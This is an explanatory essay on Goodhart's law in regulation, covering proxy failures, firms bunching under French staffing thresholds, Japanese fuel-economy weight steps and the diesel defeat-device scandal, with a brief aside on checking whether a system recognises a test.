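# Goodhart's Law in Regulatory Compliance: How Legal Thresholds Are Gamed and What a Partly Avoided Ban Achieves

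## What is Goodhart's law, and how can a law be obeyed while its purpose fails?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once somebody uses it to steer, reward or punish people. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply, and people have since applied it to education, medicine, policing and law. In law, it describes what often happens when a legislature tries to prevent a harm by writing a rule about something it can measure. People and firms then satisfy the measurement while the harm continues. For example, some diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests but polluted heavily on the road. In 2025 the lawyer Katalina Hernandez applied this concern to artificial general intelligence (AI of roughly human level across cognitive tasks), arguing that the world cannot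 accept a ban that is "80% avoided".

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly. They instead tried to control a monetary aggregate (a count of the cash and bank deposits in the economy). In a later encyclopedia entry, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that each country naturally chose the aggregate whose past relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust might explain part of this, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and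 at times unhappy".

Goodhart turned this into a law at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a joke, and said later that it rested on limited observation and no deep analysis. He contrasted it with the Lucas critique, a more developed argument from the same period, which holds that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity may be real rather than a fluke and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were gathered.

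The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that his version arguably came first. Campbell held that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. One of his examples came from police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed, which raised the clearance rate but made justice worse.

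The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities, and it reworks a line from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern gave the example of the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

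Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern describe different problems, and a legal limit can suffer from one without the others. Goodhart says that a past relationship stops holding, so it can no longer be used for prediction. Campbell says that the activity being measured deteriorates along with the measure. Strathern says that a measure stops being informative once it becomes a target. Her claim is the most sweeping because her wording allows no exceptions.

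### From a goal to a number

Lawmakers face the same difficulty as central banks in nearly everything they regulate. They usually care about a harm that has not happened yet, or about a quality, such as safety, that nobody can measure directly. So they write the rule about a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm or the goal. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that every metric is a proxy. Arrests, for example, are used to measure crime but are not the same thing. A proxy can differ from what it stands for even when nobody games it. Thomas and Uminsky cite an analysis by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who searched medical records for predictors of a future stroke and found that a colonoscopy and a benign breast lump were among the best. The records included a stroke only if the patient had seen a doctor, been tested and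 received a billing code, so the predictors largely identified people who use health care a lot.

A speed limit shows how a law gets from a goal to a proxy to a threshold. The goal is fewer deaths and injuries on the road. Police cannot observe the probability that a particular driver will hit somebody, but that probability rises with speed, which a camera can measure cheaply. The law therefore uses speed as a proxy. The legislature then sets a threshold, the value of the proxy at which a legal duty or prohibition begins, such as 50 kilometres an hour in a town. A driver who passes a school in fog at 49 obeys the law, but is probably more dangerous than one who breaks it by driving at 55 on an empty, dry road at dawn.

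Legislatures tolerate such errors because a numerical speed limit is easy to follow and enforce. A camera can check a car's speed, a driver can tell from the dashboard whether they are within the limit, and a court can enforce it without deciding what a careful person would have done. An instruction to drive safely would fit the goal better, but officers and judges would apply it unevenly.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

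In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal account, a regulator has a true goal, G, which it cannot observe. It acts on a measure, M, and permits only states of the world in which M exceeds a threshold, c. Where M measures a danger, as with speed, M must instead stay below c. A Goodhart effect occurs when pressure on M destroys the statistical relationship between M and G, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

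In the regressional variant, M is G plus noise. Suppose an inspectorate excuses the highest-scoring hospitals from inspection. A high score reflects both good care and good luck, so selecting on the score selects for both. If care and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the best estimate for a hospital that scores two points above average is that its care is only one point above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since the inspectorate can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how far to discount each score. The discount corrects the estimate but doesn't remove the noise, so Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

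The harm the noise does depends on how it is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers changes as selection grows stricter. With bell-curve noise, the correlation fades extremely slowly, and the measure keeps working for most practical purposes. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than very large values of the goal itself, the correlation among the top scorers can turn negative, so that pushing harder on the measure damages the goal. They call it weak Goodhart when the measure becomes useless and strong Goodhart when pursuing it becomes harmful. Their rough guide for errors that can cause strong Goodhart is that even when the measure and the goal correlate at 0.99 overall, selecting more strictly than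 the top 14 per cent can be counter-productive. Strathern's sentence is therefore too strong as a universal statement, because some measures still work as targets, depending on the kind of errors they make.

Extremal failure happens when pressure to improve a proxy pushes it beyond the range anyone had observed. For example, an energy code might reward builders for every reduction in air leakage from a house. In the ordinary draughty houses studied for the code, less leakage means less wasted heat and no loss to the occupants, but in a nearly airtight house without ventilation, it makes the air damp and stale. *Embedded Agency* rates this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply at some point, with no sign of the change in the earlier data.

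In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, an inspector might notice that factories with thorough safety manuals have few accidents, and order every factory to produce one. But careful management had produced both the manuals and the good safety records. The factories write the manuals but have as many accidents as before, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

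Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own aims. In a Texarkana experiment that Campbell discussed, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that one test.

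That defence is a lawyer's argument, which suggests why this variant matters most when the regulated party can afford lawyers. A firm, unlike random noise or a draughty house, has a reason to study the rule and the means to hire advisers, who can look for the weakness that is cheapest to exploit. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an adversary can deliberately bring about any of the other failures, by pushing the proxy to extremes, making the noise worse or interfering with the causes. In their simplest model, the regulator's measure equals its goal plus some extra quantity, X, and the adversary ties its own gains to X. When the regulator selects for a high measure, it also selects for a high X, which benefits the adversary.

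Publishing the rule helps the adversary further, but people need to know a rule to obey it. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, a law review article, describes sanctions as giving people both the incentive and the guidance to reshape their conduct around them. Goodhart observed that officials may also hold back when they see someone manipulating the result, because they want to show that they met the target they set.

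### Letter, purpose and the disputed border

Avoidance means arranging one's affairs to meet the letter of a rule but not its purpose, whereas evasion means breaking the rule and hiding the breach. A courier who covers his number plate and drives at 80 evades the speed limit. If the limit applies only to motor vehicles, a courier firm that switches from vans to very fast pedal cycles avoids it, and pedestrians may be no safer. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* defines the letter as the literal meaning of the text, which draws a formal line between legal and illegal acts whatever the circumstances. For example, parking in a disabled bay without a permit is an offence even for a driver who can barely walk.

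A driver who slows from 60 to 49 to escape a fine is doing what the legislature wanted, so changing behaviour in response to a rule is not always avoidance. Under the test in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, which uses "evasion" in a wider sense than the one above, a law has failed if the new conduct goes against its aim as much as the old conduct did, and otherwise it has worked as a deterrent.

Scholars of tax and regulation use a third term, creative compliance, for keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its spirit. The term describes avoidance from the point of view of the person who can truthfully claim to have complied. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska cite a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, as the classic example. In it, a nail factory with an annual target in tons makes one enormous nail. The nail is real and no instruction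 forbids it, but it is plainly not what the planners wanted.

Hood and Piotrowska found that British officials often left spending amounts unchanged but moved items from categories that ministers wanted to shrink, such as administration, to ones that ministers had promised to protect. Categories have to be defined in ordinary language, which can be interpreted loosely. Statutes have the same weakness, because even an exact threshold applies only to things that fit a verbal description.

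Governments practise creative compliance too. In 2001 Britain agreed with the Czech Republic to station British immigration officers at Prague airport, where they refused entry to passengers who seemed likely to claim asylum, most of them Czech Roma. The Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside the country of their nationality, and these passengers had not left theirs. British courts accepted that literal reading, so the Convention did not cover the passengers, even though its purpose is to protect people who are fleeing.

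The line between avoidance and evasion is disputed, and corporate tax is the best example. In one year, Google paid an effective rate of 2 per cent on its UK profits. Cornut St-Pierre (2019), in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, describes widely differing opinions on tax avoidance. Some writers regard it as ordinary planning to reduce what one owes. Others class it with fraud, because the aim and the effect are the same and the two are so hard to tell apart. *Constructing Compliance*, a study of game-playing in tax law, points out that distinguishing the letter of a rule from its spirit assumes that both sides understand its core in the same way and disagree only about its edges. If they disagree about the core, each may sincerely believe that it is the one complying, and nobody knows whether the conduct is avoidance or evasion until a court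 has ruled.

### Bans, and rules that apply before or after harm

A ban is a law that makes an act unlawful and attaches a penalty to it, apart from any exceptions in its text. A tax or licence, by contrast, allows the act if people pay or meet certain conditions. A ban does not make the act impossible, and it covers only what falls within its legal definition. Many countries ban drunk driving, for example, but drunkenness is a matter of judgement, so legislatures forbid driving with more than a stated concentration of alcohol in the blood or breath. This ban therefore relies on a proxy and a threshold, as the speed limit does.

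The alcohol limit is an ex ante rule, one that applies before any harm occurs. A driver over the limit commits an offence even if everyone gets home safely. A court or regulator applies an ex post rule after harm has occurred. A sober driver who keeps under the speed limit but injures a pedestrian in fog may still owe compensation if a careful person would have slowed down.

Ex post rules are harder to game in one respect, because the court judges the actual injury and can consider the fog, the school and the time of day. The driver has no published number to stay just beneath. Their weakness is that they apply only after somebody has been hurt. They also deter only those who expect to be found, to be shown to have caused the damage and to have money left when the claim arrives. Where a harm would be too large for anyone to pay for, or would destroy the courts, the threat of a lawsuit offers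 little protection. Lawmakers then have to rely on ex ante rules, which depend the most on proxies.

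## Why do regulated firms gather just inside a legal limit?

Firms gather just inside a legal limit because a small adjustment can spare them the full cost of the duties on the other side. Economists use the term bunching when an unusual number of firms or products sit just on the lightly regulated side of a threshold. Drivers who keep to 49 in a 50 zone are a mild example. A firm can compare the cost of each option before choosing, and a simple model shows which firms will adjust to stay inside the limit.

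### The arithmetic of staying small

Suppose a law places duties on every firm above a certain size, T, measured in staff, turnover or tonnes of stored chemicals. A firm that would prefer a larger size, x, can either stay at x and bear a fixed burden, B, or shrink to T, avoid the burden and give up some profit. The burden might consist of inspections and paperwork or, if the law forbids being above T, the fine the firm expects.

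Suppose a firm that prefers size x loses (c/2)(x − T)² in profit by shrinking to T, where c measures how costly it is to depart from the preferred size. The distance x − T is squared because profit is nearly flat around its peak, so the first small cut in size costs almost nothing and each further cut costs more than the one before. The firm shrinks if the lost profit is smaller than B, so every firm whose preferred size lies between T and T + √(2B/c) moves to T.

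With T = 100, B = 50 and c = 1, the upper end of that range is 100 + √100, or 110. A firm that would otherwise choose 104 loses 8 by shrinking to 100 and saves 50. For a firm at 110 the loss is also 50, so it has no preference. A firm at 115 would lose 112.5, so it stays there and pays. Every firm that would have been between 100 and 110 reports 100. A chart of firm sizes would show a spike at 100, no firms between 100 and 110, and the usual number above 110.

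If preferred sizes are spread evenly over that range, the firms in it escape all the duties by shrinking 5 units on average, less than 5 per cent of their activity. The burden has to quadruple for the range to double, so with B = 200, firms with preferred sizes up to 120 would shrink to the limit. At the original burden, if shrinking were four times as costly (c = 4), only those up to 105 would.

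The formula covers only firms that actually shrink. A firm that reports 100 while staying at 108 gives up no profit and risks only an inspection, so even firms well above 110 may be tempted to misreport.

### Four routes to formal compliance

Staying just under a legal limit is the simplest way to comply on paper. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) cite Sneeringer and Key's finding that American livestock firms reduced their operations to stay below the size at which stricter federal rules began.

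Other firms perform well only when they are being measured. A restaurant, for example, might scrub its kitchen the night before an announced inspection. Firms can prepare for official headcounts too. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) explain in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that French tax accounts recorded a firm's workforce as the average of headcounts on the last day of each quarter. A firm whose temporary contracts all ended the day before each count could appear to have a smaller workforce than it had for most of the year.

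A manufacturer may instead redesign whatever the law counts, as American gun makers did after Congress passed a ten-year ban in 1994 on the manufacture and sale of "semiautomatic assault weapons." A semiautomatic gun fires one shot for each pull of the trigger and reloads itself. Many hunting rifles do this too, so Congress needed a way to tell them from assault weapons. The statute named some weapons by make and model. It also covered any semiautomatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two listed features, such as a pistol grip, a folding stock, a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed features until only one was left and went on selling rifles that fired the same ammunition just as fast.

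The list of features was a poor proxy for danger, because most of them have little effect on how many people a gunman can shoot, and Congress still allowed some hunting rifles that fire more powerful cartridges. A separate ban on new magazines holding more than ten rounds addressed the danger more directly, since a gunman has to pause to reload, but people could still own and sell magazines made before the ban. But the list, like a speed limit, was easy to check. Chip designers later responded to export limits as gun makers had to the list, by building processors that fit within them.

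Firms can also leave an activity unchanged and move it out of the rule's scope. The US Clean Air Act restricts industry in counties where pollution has exceeded set limits, but exempts firms below a certain size. Ito and Sallee cite Becker and Henderson, who found that firms chose to locate in unregulated counties but found no evidence that they manipulated their size. For a polluting factory, choosing a different county was presumably cheaper than staying small. Near a staffing threshold, splitting one company of 60 people into two companies of 30 might be cheaper.

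### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to firms above a certain size, and labour lawyers and business people generally regard 50 employees as the critical number. Between 1995 and 2007, the period Garicano and colleagues studied, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (a body that consults staff) with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of the payroll. It also had to create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also became more expensive.

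A study of French firms used tax records covering about 2.2 million firms a year and concentrated on roughly 200,000 manufacturers. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so on a chart with logarithmic scales the number of firms falls along a straight line as size increases. France has more firms than this pattern implies between about 46 and 49 employees, with a peak at 49 and a sharp drop at 50. The shortage continues until about 59, after which the line resumes at the same slope but at a lower level. The United States has no such bulge below 50.

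French firms with 49 employees also tended to stay at that size. About 12 per cent of them had the same number the following year, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47 employees and 2 per cent of those with 52. Measured productivity was unusually high just below the threshold, which fits the idea that some well-run firms would otherwise have grown past it.

These estimates use a richer version of the model above. A manager compares the profit from staying at 49 workers with the profit at the preferred size after paying the regulatory costs. More able managers give up more by staying small, so they are the ones who cross the threshold. The costs can have a fixed part and a part that rises with every worker. A fixed cost produces a spike and a gap, while a cost per worker makes every firm above the threshold smaller, which shifts the upper part of the line down. From the size of that shift,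 Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The estimate ranged from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent, depending on how quickly they assumed a firm becomes harder to run as it grows. When a firm hired its fiftieth worker, the cost jumped by only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage.

They estimated the total damage at 3.4 per cent of national income, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. Both figures count the time and money spent on councils, committees and reports as waste. To justify this, they note that wages did not dip above the threshold, although one would expect a dip if workers valued the extra protection enough to accept lower pay for it. They concede, however, that safety committees might prevent accidents and so save public money, a benefit the figures would miss.

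A more serious problem is that many of these firms may not have had 49 employees. The working paper *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* compares the sizes employers declared in tax documents with sizes reconstructed from individual workers' social security records. The peak at 49 and the lasting drop after it appear only in the declared figures. The paper concludes that a large proportion of employers manipulate the number they declare. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a policy brief by the French research institute IPP, suggests that this is easy because the legal headcount is hard to calculate and nobody publishes it. In practice, some duties therefore depend on whatever the employer declares, and the consequences of a false declaration seem minor.

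Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating could explain much, because employers who lie to the authorities risk large fines and prison. They also found a break at 50 in social security data, though a less clear one, and those data gave similar estimates. The two groups disagree about what similar records show. The cluster of declared sizes at 49 is well established, but the number of firms that really stayed small is uncertain, and the estimate of lost national income depends on that number.

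A firm that has 55 workers but knowingly declares 49 has evaded the rule without limiting its growth. Its workers may still go without a works council, as they would if the firm had stayed small. Bunching in official data is therefore good evidence that a rule fails to reach some of the firms it was meant to cover, but weaker evidence that it has changed what firms do.

Not every threshold produces a visible cluster. Garicano and colleagues mention research on Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found slower growth just below size thresholds but relatively little effect on the overall distribution of firms. They suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or poor employment data may explain the weak effect.

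### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japanese carmakers bunched by moving up to a weight threshold, because Japan's fuel-economy standards, in place since 1979, set easier targets for heavier cars. There is a case for easier targets, since bringing a large car up to a single national figure would usually cost more than bringing a small one up to it. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, a weight-based standard was more efficient than a flat one when firms could not trade compliance credits, but a flat standard with trading was more efficient still.

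The targets fall in steps as weight increases. Under the standard in force from 2001 to 2008, the target dropped from 13 kilometres per litre to 10.5 once a car weighed 1,520 kilograms. An extra ten kilograms could lower a car's target by about a fifth. Each manufacturer had to meet an average across all the cars it sold, so a lower target for one model helped the whole company.

Ito and Sallee sorted the models on sale into bands 10 kilograms wide. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of models in each band, leaving out the bands at the steps, and used it to estimate how many models those omitted bands would have held without the incentive. At 1,520 kilograms they counted 285 more models than expected over the eight years, or 3.75 times the predicted number. At 2,020 kilograms the number was 8.5 times the prediction. They estimated that about 10 per cent of models on the Japanese market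 had gained weight because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. They regard this weight gain as a lower bound because they assumed no car had moved up by more than one step.

In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with narrower steps at different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. This move is stronger evidence that firms were responding to the rule than the clusters themselves, because any engineering reason for making cars weigh 1,520 kilograms is unlikely to have changed in the same year as the rule. Buyers could get a subsidy for models that met the new standard, so the later clusters may partly reflect that incentive.

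Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the rule encouraged some carmakers to do the opposite of what it was meant to achieve. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the added weight causes about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars, at a cost of $1 billion. They applied the 10 per cent figure to all 5 million cars sold in a year, but that figure is a share of models, and their data did not record how many of each model were sold. If the heavier models sold poorly, the number of deaths would be lower.

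A sloping standard without steps would have produced no clusters, but it would still have rewarded extra size. The United States adopted one based on a car's footprint, the area between its wheels. Ito and Sallee cite Whitefoot and Skerlos, who predicted from engineering estimates that manufacturers would respond to tighter American standards by making cars larger. Such a change is harder to detect because there is no step where cars would cluster.

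### When pushing on a measure becomes useless or harmful

The Japanese carmakers had no regulatory reason to add weight beyond a step unless they could reach the next one. Other rules reward people for pushing a measure as far as they can. For example, a regulator might give licences only to the highest-scoring applicants, and then raise the pass mark. Under such rules, further pressure on the measure can become useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart, or harmful, which they call strong Goodhart.

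In the proofs, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the gap between the measure, M, and the goal, G, and only candidates whose M is above a cut-off, m, pass. The effect of raising m depends on the tail of the gap, meaning how quickly very large gaps become rare.

Suppose that G is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the gap follows an exponential distribution. If an exponential gap is known to exceed some size, the expected excess is the same whatever that size is. Once the cut-off is above 1, every candidate needs a positive gap to pass. Among those that pass, the amount by which a candidate clears the cut-off is unrelated to its G, so the correlation between measure and goal is exactly zero. Raising the cut-off further neither helps nor harms the goal, which is weak Goodhart.

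If the gap follows a power law, very large values are much more common, and a gap that passes a higher minimum exceeds it by more on average. If the density of the gap falls as 1/ξ^β, a gap of at least x exceeds x by x/(β − 2) on average. With β = 5 and a cut-off of 4, a candidate with G = 1 needs a gap of at least 3 and, if it passes, clears the cut-off by 1 on average. A candidate with G = 0 needs a gap of at least 4 and, if it passes, clears the cut-off by 1.33 on average. Among candidates who pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher, which is strong Goodhart.

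"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. In this example, as the cut-off gets higher, the average G among the selected candidates rises at first, then falls back to what it would have been with no selection. The regulator loses the benefit of the test but is no worse off than without it. A high cut-off can also help the regulator. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme gaps, the top scores mostly reflect high values of the goal, and the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1.

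These results assume that the gap is independent of the goal, so bad candidates are no more likely than good ones to have a large gap. That is often unrealistic, since a firm with poor safety has more reason to manipulate its safety score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case without independence, in which the gap has the thickest tails for the worst candidates. The gap still averages zero and has the same variance for every candidate, but as the regulator demands higher scores, the expected goal falls without limit. The regulator would then be much better off with no test.

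Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined two cases in which the goal and the gap may be correlated. In one, both follow bell curves. As the cut-off rises, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected candidates always approaches zero, but the goal keeps improving as long as it varies more than the gap does. They call this benign Goodhart. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the gap a variance of 1, the expected goal among those selected is about 0.8 times the cut-off when the two are independent, and about 0.71 times when their covariance is 1. A regulator who looked only at the correlation would abandon a measure that was still working.

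In the other case, the gap has a heavy tail and its largest values tend to occur where the goal is low. Raising the cut-off m on the measure then drives the expected goal towards zero, the lowest value it can take. A thinner tail makes this fall faster, because a very large gap is then even more likely to have come from a candidate with a very low goal. The expected goal shrinks roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. At a cut-off of 10, and with the gap's minimum set at 1, it is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.001 when b is 4. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which candidates make large errors as well as how often those errors occur.

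El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough guide implies that, where errors can cause strong Goodhart, a regulator would need a correlation of 0.99995 between proxy and goal to select the top 1 per cent safely. Hardly any legal proxy could reach that level. Legislators would learn more from the extreme cases, and from whether the most dangerous firms also have the largest gaps between proxy and goal, than from the overall correlation.

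The theorems cannot predict how well a particular statute will work. They describe selection from a fixed set of candidates, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say they considered only settings without adversarial players. A regulated firm can pay to enlarge its own gap, so the tail depends partly on what lawyers and engineers can achieve and what they charge. Most legal limits are also pass-or-fail. A firm that has reached 49 employees gains nothing more under the rule by cutting to 40, so it applies much less pressure than a candidate competing for the top score.

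A pass-or-fail limit is better judged by how much danger can remain in something that just passes. A French firm that actually cut its staff from 55 to 49 became about a tenth smaller. An American rifle maker, however, could meet the 1994 feature test by removing a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor, which left the rifle about as deadly as before.

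## How did diesel cars pass the test and pollute the road?

A diesel car that passed the European emissions test could emit several times the legal limit on an ordinary road. The test took place in a laboratory, and manufacturers knew in advance exactly how it would run. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test, which was plainly illegal. Other manufacturers set up their engines so that the pollution controls worked well in test conditions and much less well outside them. Courts still disagree about how much of this was lawful.

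### The limit and the laboratory test

Nitrogen oxides, or NOx, are gases formed when nitrogen and oxygen react in the heat and pressure of an engine. They harm health, especially in towns, and contribute to ozone and fine particles. The European Union limits how much NOx a new car may emit and has tightened the limit in stages called Euro standards. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), the limit for diesel cars fell from 500 milligrams per kilometre under Euro 3 to 180 under Euro 5 and 80 under Euro 6, which covered all newly registered cars from September 2015. The limits were meant to make the air cleaner, and regulators used the NOx a car produced in a laboratory as the proxy for that goal.

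From 1990 until 2017, laboratories tested cars using the New European Driving Cycle, a schedule of speeds. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed the schedule for 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. Before the test, technicians left the car in a room at 20 to 30°C. The test had no hills, hard acceleration, traffic or bad weather, and the air conditioning stayed off.

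*Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) explains that the test conditions had to be narrow so that laboratories could compare different cars and hold every manufacturer to the same standard. But because the test never changed, engineers could work out what the engine would be doing at each second of it and clean up the exhaust only under those conditions.

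Manufacturers had reasons to weaken their cars' emission controls. One common control, exhaust gas recirculation, feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. This lowers the oxygen level and the temperature of combustion, so less NOx forms. It generally also raises fuel consumption and produces more soot, as Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) explained in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a judgment on diesel emissions. A computer adjusts the flow from moment to moment, and the manufacturer decides at which temperatures, speeds and loads to cut it back. Meyer, Bernard and colleagues (2023) write in *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* that weaker controls could also make a car cheaper to build and easier to develop. They add that manufacturers, or companies hired by them, did most of the testing in Europe, on cars the manufacturers had selected.

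### Volkswagen's illegal software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of violating American emissions standards. Software in the company's EA189 diesel engines monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car being tested on rollers can reach 120 kilometres an hour without anyone turning the steering wheel, which rarely happens on a road. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls properly. Otherwise it switched to a mode in which the car emitted far more NOx. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

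With a few exceptions, European and American law ban "defeat devices", systems that weaken a car's emission controls in normal use. Volkswagen broke that ban and hid the breach, so its conduct was evasion.

The Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016) later showed how small a change to the test could stop the software from recognising it. British engineers ran the laboratory cycle on a Skoda, a Volkswagen Group brand, with the engine already warm, then ran it again with the fast section at the start instead of the end. The engine had much the same work to do, but the software no longer recognised the test, and emissions rose sharply. The engineers repeated the check on popular diesel cars from other manufacturers, and also drove the cycle on an outdoor track and at speeds 10 per cent higher. They found no sign of test recognition outside the Volkswagen Group.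 Altering a test slightly is a useful way to check whether a system, including an AI system, is recognising it.

The punishment depended heavily on where the cars were sold. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice and set aside more than $9.7 billion for settlements. By early 2019 no EU member state had penalised a manufacturer under the rules for approving cars for sale, although some had used other laws. For example, Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, and the Dutch consumer authority fined it €450,000, the maximum for unfair commercial practices.

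### What on-road measurement showed

Researchers found the wider gap between laboratory and road emissions by fitting cars with portable emissions measurement systems, sets of gas analysers that travel in the car and connect to its exhaust pipe. The European Commission's own scientists reported a significant gap from such measurements in 2011, four years before the Volkswagen scandal.

Franco and colleagues at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, then assembled the largest set of measurements published by then. It covered 15 modern diesel cars from six manufacturers, driven for more than 140 hours and 6,400 kilometres in Europe and the United States. Their NOx emissions averaged 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit. The cleanest car just met the limit, and the dirtiest emitted 25.4 times the limit. Much of the pollution came in bursts of a few seconds,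 usually during ordinary driving such as climbing a hill or pulling away from a standstill. The American results came from ICCT-sponsored tests that led US regulators to investigate Volkswagen.

After the scandal, government agencies tested many more cars. The ICCT's *Road tested* compiled results for 541 cars, most measured with portable equipment. Euro 5 cars averaged 4.1 times their limit and Euro 6 cars 4.5 times theirs. Only 10 per cent of the Euro 6 cars would have met the limit on the road. This larger sample probably gives a better idea of the typical car, because two of the 15 cars in the 2014 study emitted about 25 times the limit and raised its average. If that average counted each car equally, the other 13 averaged about 4.4 times the limit.

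The British programme helps show where the gap came from. Its engineers took cars from hire fleets, so that manufacturers could not prepare them, and measured each one in several settings. The Euro 6 cars averaged 41 milligrams per kilometre in the official test, about half the limit. The average rose to 78 when the engineers repeated the cycle with a warm engine. It was roughly 350, about four and a half times higher, when they ran the same schedule of speeds on an outdoor track, also with a warm engine, and 500 on public roads.

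Most of the increase therefore appeared even when the cars were driven as in the test. The measuring equipment and a passenger added about 220 kilograms, but the engineers calculated that this raised emissions by 10 per cent at most. Cars tested on colder days generally emitted more. The official procedure for setting the resistance of the rollers also contributed to the difference.

Tighter limits still reduced emissions on the road. On British roads the Euro 6 cars emitted less than half as much NOx as the Euro 5 cars, which averaged 1,135 milligrams per kilometre. The Department for Transport estimated that on-road emissions fell by about 40 per cent between 2000 and 2014, while the limit fell by 85 per cent.

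### Whether tuning to the test was legal

The British engineers asked manufacturers about the high readings and learned that many cars reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cold weather. A thermal window is the range of temperatures in which the controls work fully. Manufacturers said they needed one because moisture condenses in cold pipes and traps soot, which can eventually block the system. The Department for Transport saw evidence that engines would suffer damage without some restriction of this kind. But the official test took place at 20 to 30°C, while the average temperature in Britain is about 9°C, so a car could pass even if its controls worked at reduced strength for much of the year.

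EU law defines a defeat device as any design element that senses conditions such as temperature or speed in order to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in normal use. The law bans these devices, with exceptions for protecting the engine from damage and operating the car safely. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the ban widely and the exceptions narrowly. In December 2020 it held that only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard while driving could justify a defeat device, so preventing gradual clogging did not justify one. In July 2022 it ruled against thermal windows that weakened the controls below 15°C or above 33°C, because temperatures outside that range are normal in the EU.

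Meyer and colleagues, also at the ICCT, reanalysed old test results to estimate how many models had devices that these rulings prohibited. For each kind of test, they set one threshold for suspicious emissions and a higher one for extreme emissions. In road tests, these were 2.1 and 4 times the NOx limit. Of about 1,400 government tests in controlled settings, 85 per cent of those on Euro 5 cars and 77 per cent of those on early Euro 6 cars gave suspicious results. About 42 per cent of all the tests gave extreme results, which the researchers took to mean that a prohibited device was almost certainly present. High emissions are only indirect evidence of a device. There is stronger evidence for 66 models whose manufacturers had described to regulators a strategy that the court's interpretation would prohibit.

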